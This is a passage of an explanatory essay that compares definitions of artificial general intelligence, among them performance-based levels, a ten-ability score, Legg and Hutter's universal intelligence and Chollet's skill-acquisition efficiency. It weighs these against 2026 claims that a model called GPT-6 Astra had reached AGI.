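# Adaptability, self-modification and scale as routes to artificial general intelligence

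## The three claims and the ideas needed to test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine intelligence as broad as human intelligence, unlike that of a program that only plays chess. People agree on little beyond that. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe a hypothetical stage at which a machine can match or exceed human cognitive abilities on any task, and they add that academics have no consensus on what would qualify.

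The phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from a small group of researchers who, according to the AGI Society, wanted a separate name for the field's original goal after mainstream AI had turned to problem-specific work. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel (2011) recalls that when he asked friends for a book title in about 2002, Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races.

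By autumn 2026 company leaders were speaking of AGI as already here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

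Some of the people who had used the term when it was unfashionable disagreed. Goertzel, who had been working with Astra, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how much data such models need. He thought a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could already attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

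These people disagree partly about machines and partly about the meaning of a word. Sceptics often also complain that companies neglect adaptability (the ability to become competent at unfamiliar tasks from little experience) because they really want a replacement for employees. The three claims, about the machines, the word and the companies' motives, need different evidence.

### The route, definition and aim claims

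The route claim is about how machines come to have general intelligence. It has three premises:

1. General intelligence is mainly the ability to learn new things efficiently.
2. Scale alone does not supply that ability.
3. Systems that change themselves do supply it.

Scale means either the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the amount of data and computation used in training, or the amount of computation used to run the model afterwards. Astra's training run, which used more than 100,000 processors, is an example of the first kind. Letting a finished model work on a question for an hour instead of a minute is an example of the second. An argument against the first kind may not apply to the second.

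Bach's remark is a fair statement of premise 1. The idea is that nobody can prepare a machine for everything, so what matters is how it handles tasks it wasn't prepared for. Agüera y Arcas replies that predicting the next word of a text well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters this seemingly narrow skill can do things nobody directly trained it to do. If he's right, very broad preparation may leave few tasks that are unfamiliar in a way that matters, and efficient learning becomes only one of several ingredients of general intelligence.

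The important word in premise 2 is "alone". Brockman rejects the premise, or comes close to it. He told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was over and that they would reach AGI. By contrast, R&D World reports that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, praised the psychologist Gary Marcus for his long campaign on the limits of language models. But a limit on language models is not necessarily a limit on scale, since someone could think that predicting text is the wrong thing to scale up and still want enormous computers for something else. Scale may also be necessary for AGI even if it is not enough alone.

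Premise 3 gets the least attention, and the other two don't support it. Even if efficient learning is central to general intelligence and scale doesn't provide it, something other than self-modification might, such as a good system of notes. Self-modification also doesn't guarantee improvement. A program that edits its own code at random will soon break. Premise 3 therefore needs separate evidence from systems that modify themselves and become better learners as a result.

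The definition claim is that AGI, properly defined, requires adaptability or self-modification. Because this is a claim about what a term means, no experiment on a machine can settle it. We can instead read what the people who proposed definitions wrote, and ask which definition describes something worth naming.

The "or" in that claim joins two very different requirements. An observer can test adaptability from outside by giving the system an unfamiliar task and watching how it does. Self-modification is an internal process, and a system could be highly adaptable without it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether AGI would mean a language model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and that whether its memory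 sits in the model itself or in a written scratchpad is a detail. He accepted something close to the adaptability half of the definition claim and dismissed the self-modification half. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI "requires learning" may result from the difference between these two requirements.

The aim claim has two premises: that the labs optimise for replacing workers, and that doing so reduces general capability. There is at least suggestive evidence for the first. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes OpenAI's long-standing goal of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Keep the Future Human* says that corporate spending on AGI is driven by productivity for society and profit for the companies, and that most companies are quite honest about both. But a profit motive doesn't by itself show an intention to replace anyone, because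 a company can also sell productivity by making employees faster, which is more or less what Goertzel got from Astra.

The second premise is harder to establish, because it compares what the labs built with what they would have built otherwise. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had cancelled its video generator, Sora, to concentrate its efforts. OpenAI therefore gave up a product in order to focus, but the cancellation doesn't show whether it also gave up any general capability.

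Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose machines can reach human breadth only by rewriting themselves, labs fund that research generously, and "AGI" is best defined as the ability to do what people can do, by whatever means. Then only the route claim is true. Suppose instead that the proper definition requires fast learning, and that larger training runs produce it even though the labs were focused on office work all along. Then only the definition claim is true. Finally, suppose labs train their models on invoices and spreadsheets until their other abilities get worse, larger models and more varied data would have fixed the problem, and AGI is properly defined by performance. Then only the aim claim is true.

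Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't automatically support the others. For example, a leaked memo about replacing accountants would not be evidence either way on whether scale leads to artificial general intelligence.

### How a model learns and runs

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The smallest possible example has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input *x* by it. Say *w* is 3 and *x* is 2, so the output is 6, and say the right answer, *y*, was 10. Training nudges the weight to shrink the squared error, (*wx* − *y*)², by the rule

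new *w* = *w* − η × 2*x*(*wx* − *y*),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the nudge. With η at 0.05 the weight moves from 3 to 3.8 and the output from 6 to 7.6, which is still wrong but closer. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and their training repeats a step of this general kind an enormous number of times.

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. The network processes a vast collection of text and predicts each next word or word fragment. Given "the kettle is on the", it might assign "stove" a probability of 0.1. If the next word in the text is "stove", the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 2.3. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. No one has to label the text by hand, because the correct next word is already in it.

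Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. For example, a model attempts the same algebra problem ten times, and a checking program finds three attempts correct. The update then makes the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the other seven less probable. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which proposes building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman recalls being struck by this less famous part of the paper.

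After training, the company runs the model for its users, and the weights normally stay fixed. If a user corrects the model's French on Monday, the weights are the same on Tuesday. This is what critics mean when they complain that language models have stopped learning.

They can still learn in one sense, though, by using the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. If text in the window explains that *plim* means two and *dax* means plus in an invented language, a good model asked for *plim dax plim* will answer four. This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up a task from its input with no change to its weights. Once the text leaves the window, the model loses what it learned unless something puts the text back.

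Putting it back is one job of the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what information is kept between steps. A simple harness might save the three lines about *plim* and *dax* in a file and paste them in at the start of every new conversation. The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

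An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that the model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra was asked to book a tennis court. An agent given that task might open the club's website, find that the evening is fully booked, try the following morning and fill in the form.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, a system that correctly answers 83 of a hundred mathematics problems with known answers scores 83%. One expert in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* cautions that a high score establishes strong performance on that benchmark, but can't by itself establish that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 figures also show that a score reflects both the model and its harness.

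### A ladder of change

"Learning" and "changing itself" can refer to anything from trivial to drastic changes in a system, so it helps to order these changes by how deep they go.

| Rung | What changes | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a note | Information kept outside the model | An agent records that a client wants dates in British form, and reads the note next week |
| Updating weights | The numbers inside the network | A model trains for ten minutes on translations that a user has corrected |
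| Altering the learning procedure | The rule behind all later updates | A system finds that its updates overshoot, and halves its learning rate |
| Rewriting code | The software the system runs on | An agent rewrites the part of its harness that picks which notes to load |
| Building a successor | A new system takes over from the old one | A model chooses the data and writes the training program for its replacement |

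A higher rung means a deeper change, not a more intelligent system. A model that only keeps notes could easily outperform one that adjusts its own learning rate badly.

Self-modification is when a system decides to change its own weights, code or learning procedure, rather than merely storing new information. Pretraining doesn't qualify, because although it alters every weight in the network, engineers choose the data, the learning rule and when to stop. A model that updates its weights every night on a schedule fixed by its makers is also doing ordinary learning, even if it learns a lot. If the model itself judges that its Portuguese is weak, assembles a set of exercises and starts the training run, that is self-modification, even if the arithmetic of the update is identical.

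Notes fail the first condition, even when the system freely chooses to write them. But the boundary is less clear here than the definition implies. An agent that writes "always check the units before answering" and reads the line at the start of every job has permanently changed its own behaviour, and an observer might not be able to tell it from an agent whose weights had changed. This is why Brockman can treat the location of memory as a detail. He told Stratechery that writing things down in a scratchpad has gone "unreasonably far".

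A defender of self-modification can answer that a note holds only what someone can put into words, which isn't enough to teach a person the violin, and that it takes up room in the context window every time the model needs it. Brockman reports that over the year OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote instructions showing its models how to do various jobs, and that a number of these now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself. Here more capable weights worked better than the notes. But OpenAI trained those weights, on its largest run so far, so this is evidence for learning in the weights but not for self-modification.

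The top rung is an odd case because a model that builds a successor changes the line of models rather than its own weights. It still belongs on the ladder because it is the most likely setting for recursive self-improvement, in which an improved system is better at making the next improvement. Models already do some of the work on this rung. Fried reports that OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* puts its research organisation's use of agents in mid-August 2026 at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It also states that people still set the research priorities and judge the results. So OpenAI's models are doing a good deal of the work of building their successors, but on the test of who decides, people still make the decision to build them.

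## Definitions of AGI that count what a system can do

Most published definitions of AGI specify the results a system must achieve and leave its builders free to choose the method. Such a definition can't easily require self-modification, which is a method, but it can require learning after release if some of the tasks are impossible without it.

### Paid work as the yardstick

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd says that meeting this definition would mean you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Writing before Astra came out, he thought AI clearly did not yet meet it.

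The charter's definition doesn't mention learning, but a lot of paid work involves it. A new accountant spends the first few months learning which clients pay late and how each partner likes the reports, and an AI that forgot this every evening would probably lose the job to someone who remembered it. The definition therefore requires only as much learning as the work does. If an AI could do the accounts well enough by relying on a good file of notes, it would meet the definition's requirement for that job.

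Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, approve of the charter's definition because it does not depend on mechanism and because economic value can be measured. But they point out that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also note that a system earns nothing until somebody uses it, so a machine that could do the work might never qualify if the law kept it off the market. A definition based on earnings could also include systems that are not generally intelligent. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention a reported understanding between OpenAI and Microsoft that AGI means an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent.

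*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, takes a newer economic approach that looks at the whole economy instead of at jobs or profits. It defines a series of thresholds, including one for "minimal AGI", by how AI would transform the economy once it crosses them. Imas notes that AI agents have improved exponentially while the broader economy seems almost unchanged. He explains that this is partly because a single agent working alone is the wrong thing to look at, since companies depend on many workers cooperating. The essay therefore separates competence, or skill at particular tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability of agents to work together. AI might become "supercompetent", "supercooperative" or both, and the essay reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for AI that is both.

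The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm stops growing when organising work inside it costs more than buying the work elsewhere. Agents that coordinate at low cost could remove that limit, which is why coordination matters so much here. Imas expects coordination to bring the most visible changes, although most benchmarks don't measure it.

Neither the competence threshold nor the coordination threshold requires a particular mechanism, so agents with fixed weights could in principle cross both. This makes the approach useful for forecasting wages, which Imas expects to change before employment does. It is less useful for deciding whether a machine is intelligent, because the same agents might transform one economy and have little effect on another whose laws restrict them.

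### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues propose a grid. One axis is generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do, and the other is performance, meaning how well it does them compared with people.

| Level | Performance | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
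| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its written English is measured against that of literate adults who are fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A model that beats half of all skilled adults at three tasks out of ten, but is only a little better than a beginner at the other seven, is therefore an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT roughly this assessment in September 2023, rating it Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks. A September 2025 revision of the paper still listed Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". Morris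 and colleagues don't specify exactly what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high but short of 100%, since no individual person is good at everything.

The grid helps to explain why people misunderstand each other when they discuss AGI, because they can use the term for machines at very different levels. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's charter definition at about the Exceptional level. They put the claim in a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that AGI had already arrived at Emerging, three levels lower.

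Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that generality is the key property, and that the language models of 2023 had it. The models could discuss almost any topic in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a task from a few examples. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that the level of intelligence is a separate dimension, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He also calls language an "AGI-complete" task, arguing that mastering it brings many other abilities. Musser points out that this doesn't hold for people, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

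Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but also require performance. They don't think a model's generality is good enough yet if it can attempt mathematics but isn't reliably correct. This standard seems right for marking when machines can stand in for people, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's date is better for marking when machines stopped being single-purpose tools. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition requires no learning beyond in-context learning, which the models of 2023 already had.

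"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, goes further and requires a general system to be able to learn new skills. It does not require self-modification, because it holds that a definition should concern "capabilities, not processes". The reason it gives for requiring learning is that nobody can optimise a system in advance for every use people will find for it, so a system that can't learn will eventually meet a task it can't do. The paper doesn't say whether what the system learns has to last, so it is unclear whether a model that masters a new card game within one conversation and then forgets it would meet the requirement.

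*Levels* also has a fairly coarse idea of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that it treats a system as either narrow or general, and they proposed five grades of generality instead. The grid also doesn't come with a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on *Levels* with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that existing benchmarks neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines robustly with people.

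### Ten human abilities and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over more than a century by giving people many tests and grouping the ones on which the same people tend to do well. One standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities and derived their own list of ten from the rest.

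Each ability is worth 10%, and the AGI score is the sum.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
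| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

On-the-spot reasoning is worth ten points: two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), one for planning, one for adaptation and four for induction. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one has to find the rule behind a pattern. A system takes one set in words and one in pictures. For each set, it gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. GPT-5 got two of the four points for induction.

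The adaptation point depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice is right or wrong, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. A system gets the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors, and GPT-5 didn't get it.

In the table, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to continually learn new information. A tester might show the system several named cartoon aliens and ask for their names after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or teach it an invented cipher and have it encrypt a message days later. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools off, so that the system can't look back at the conversation.

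The usual remedy is to put everything the model might need into a very long context window. The paper calls this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability covers for a missing one, and criticizes it as expensive and unworkable for tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated context.

This definition requires learning after release, because AGI means a score of 100%, but it doesn't require self-modification. The authors suggest that long-term memory might be a small add-on module whose weights keep adjusting to experience, and such a module could run on a schedule its makers set. They use a separate name, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research by itself and produce markedly better successors. They think Recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI.

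Adding the ten scores together is the weakest part of the scheme. A system could score 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next, which the authors compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst component. But taking that analogy literally and scoring each system by its lowest ability would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, despite an obvious improvement of thirty points between them.

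Testers also have a good deal of discretion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the weights, the rule for combining them and the conditions for testing memory among the choices that the underlying psychology doesn't settle. The memory conditions are directly relevant to Brockman's remark that whether memory sits in the model or in a scratchpad is a detail. A model that depends on a file of notes can lose up to ten points if the file counts as an external tool, but might pass most of the memory tests if it counts as part of the system.

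No 2026 model has an official score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the scores in the original paper. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a good harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

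### The declarations of September 2026

The announcements that AGI had arrived used none of these definitions. Brockman said of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, and that Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society likewise found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

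Other critics supplied the missing definition. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation, told Information Age that the claims about Astra have serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was very confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a fair way to attack the claim under the Levels, because a system doesn't qualify for a given level if it can't do tasks that people typically can. But Walsh only predicted such failures and didn't report any.

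Forrester, a consultancy, argues instead that AGI is here but barely competent, and that independent critics keep changing the criteria. Its example is Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with a different list, ten tasks he had chosen for a bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of these tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The complaint has some merit, although a critic can hardly apply the paper's definition to Astra when nobody has published Astra's score on it.

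The AGI Society tried to settle the matter by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 had independently tested Astra on its puzzles. So there was good evidence on mathematics, coding, computer use and unfamiliar puzzles.

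There was no direct evidence for some of the older proposals. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain, the Society could cite only earlier GPT models. Its survey also includes physical challenges, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which a definition limited to cognitive tasks would exclude. The Society holds that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

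It also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build but doesn't count towards Astra's generality.

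The choice of definition matters more as systems get closer to AGI. Ten years ago a vague definition did no harm, because every machine failed every serious version. By September 2026, whether a system counted as AGI depended on the definition. Astra easily met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, nobody had shown that it met the charter's, and its score on the ten abilities was unknown.

### Whether memorised skill could pass

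A general objection to defining AGI by performance is that benchmarks measure skill and not intelligence, as François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), his argument is that developers can produce skill with enough training data, and that this skill does not imply a general ability to reason. A system drilled on every task in a thousand-task exam could score 100% and still fail a new task. A longer exam would require more training but have the same flaw. Chollet concludes that a definition should count learning itself.

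Defenders reply that human-level breadth is too wide to reach by drilling a system on individual tasks. In one of the simplest items in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, the system has to follow instructions for changing a list, such as reversing it or removing an element. They name twelve operations, so a sequence of ten can take 12¹⁰ forms, or about 62 billion, even before counting the different possible lists. A system can't pass by having seen the answers, so it must have learned the procedure.

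Both groups add similar safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues tell evaluators to rephrase questions and try similar ones, because companies sometimes train on material very close to the tests. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. A system that passes most of the tasks, including new ones, may still have an undiscovered weakness, but they think that weakness would be too specialised to matter in practice.

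This rules out memorised answers, but Chollet's objection also covers memorised procedures. A model that has seen millions of lists in training may handle all 62 billion sequences and still be very bad at learning a kind of task that its training didn't cover. The list test can't reveal this weakness, but tasks invented after training, such as the aliens and the cipher, can at least partly reveal it. The reply therefore works best for definitions that already include some learning, and worst for a fixed list of skills.

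Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also favour the defenders. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. OpenAI couldn't have trained it on the particular hidden puzzles, so the result is hard to explain by memorised solutions, though practice on similar games may have helped.

The performance definitions mostly ignore how much teaching or practice a system needs to learn a task. Two systems that know the cipher a week later get the same mark, even if one needed a single explanation and the other ten thousand examples. The card-sorting test does limit the mistakes a system may make while it works out the rule, but that test is worth only one point in a hundred.

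## Definitions of AGI that count how well a system learns

Performance definitions mostly ignore how much teaching a system needs, so some researchers define intelligence by how a system gains skills rather than by the skills themselves. Three of the four definitions below describe intelligence in general and set no threshold for AGI. The fourth comes from researchers who want to stop using the term AGI. All four still matter to the claim that AGI requires adaptability by definition, because people who make that claim usually have a similar definition of intelligence in mind.

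### Reward across every possible environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, worked with Marcus Hutter on *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common, and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
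- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets.
- Σ adds up the results over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
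- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial exists that fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

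Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward in all three scores about 0.079, roughly eighty times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

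The formula has no term for learning, but an agent can't get a high score without it, because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Learning quickly also raises the score. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the reward halves each round. An agent that earns nothing in the first five rounds has lost 31/32 of the total. But the rule π never changes. The agent learns only in the sense that the same rule gives different actions after different histories, much as a language model with fixed weights gives different answers after different texts. This is true even of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score.

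Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition and looks for a substitute that can evaluate real agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further objections. The first is that the length of a program depends on the computer it runs on. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and Deep Blue would score much higher. The second is that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. Legg and Hutter admit the first problem but expect it to matter little for highly intelligent machines. The second follows from using Occam's razor, so whether it is a fault depends on whether the patterns we meet in the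 world are mostly simple.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient knowledge and resources" sets three conditions. The system must be finite, with limited speed and memory. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. It must also be open, so that people can ask it or tell it anything, including information that contradicts its existing beliefs.

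A program that sorts a list doesn't meet Wang's definition of intelligence, because it has a perfect procedure and enough time to run it. Wang therefore gives ordinary software no intelligence at all. He sees the opposite of intelligence as an ability that never changes, which in animals we call instinct. He thinks instinct is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment.

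"Adaptation" here means trying to adapt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A farmer who plants according to twenty years of weather records is adapting, even if a freak drought ruins the crop. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also reads Wang as defining intelligence by effort rather than success. A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts.

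Legg and Hutter had objected to earlier definitions that mention limited resources, including one by Wang. They argued that if the limits are unavoidable, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If the limits are avoidable, it would be odd to call an unbelievably powerful machine unintelligent just because it had all the computation it needed. They added that a rat with human-level reasoning would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that people don't usually call it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best.

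I side with neither completely.

The rat example doesn't count against Wang's definition, because he doesn't divide ability by brain size. The powerful machine is a stronger objection, although he could answer that no machine has enough resources for an unlimited variety of tasks.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a rough measure of intelligence, the rate S′(t) at which a system's skill S(t) changes over time. A finished program that scores 90 today and 90 next month has an S′ of zero. A system that climbs from 20 to 50 in thirty days gains an average of one point a day, so by this measure it is more intelligent than the finished program, though less skilled. However, a system already scoring 99 out of 100 has almost no room to improve, so a tester would have to keep finding harder or newer tasks.

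### Skill for a given amount of knowledge and experience

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The formula takes the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

ω × θ × Σ p × GD ÷ (P + E).

Here θ is the skill the task requires and ω is the value we place on reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training that get the system to that skill, and p is the probability of each. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time therefore gets less credit.

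The other three terms, like Legg and Hutter's K, compare the lengths of programs. The solution is the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies.
- Experience, E, is the relevant information in the training that is new to the system, added up step by step and divided by the length of the solution. Repeating a lesson adds nothing if the system has already absorbed it, but counts again if it hasn't.
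- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the third correctly. The simplest rule that fits past data may therefore fail on new data, and GD measures how far that rule falls short of what the new data requires.

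Suppose a task has a solution 1,000 bits long, and two systems, A and B, start with 200 bits of it. Ten training examples each supply 80 of the missing bits. A learns each example from a single viewing, while B has to see each one a thousand times, for a total of 10,000 viewings. A third system, C, needs only one example, because its makers built in 920 bits of the solution. All three end up equally skilled. Let ω, θ and p be 1, and let GD be 0.5 for A and B. C's GD can't exceed 0.08, because it lacks only 80 of the 1,000 bits at the start.

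| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 10 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 800 | 0.08 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 at most |
| Rank by final skill | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Chollet's score | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.08 at most |

Systems A and B rank equally under a performance definition, but A scores about 800 times higher on Chollet's measure. C needs the fewest examples, but it ranks second because its makers built in most of the solution, which Chollet's measure also takes into account.

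If the tasks stay the same, a defender of performance definitions can fairly reply that B's slowness hardly matters. B needs the 10,000 examples only once, and its owners can then make a million copies that all have the skill. If every customer's task is different, or if tasks change each month, B has to start again each time and A's advantage returns.

The measure also counts whatever a language model learned about a task in pretraining as priors, so a model that learns a new board game from one page of rules gets less credit if its training data described a thousand similar games. Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers its score. In practice, nobody can say how much of a solution a model's weights already contain. Chollet accepts that a full count of prior knowledge is impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. This is part of the reasoning behind his ARC tests.

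He doesn't present his formula as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because we also call people intelligent for what they do with knowledge they acquired long ago.

Chollet limits his definition to human tasks and rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He notes that people are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but do badly at finding the longest. He concludes that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense.

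### Dropping generality

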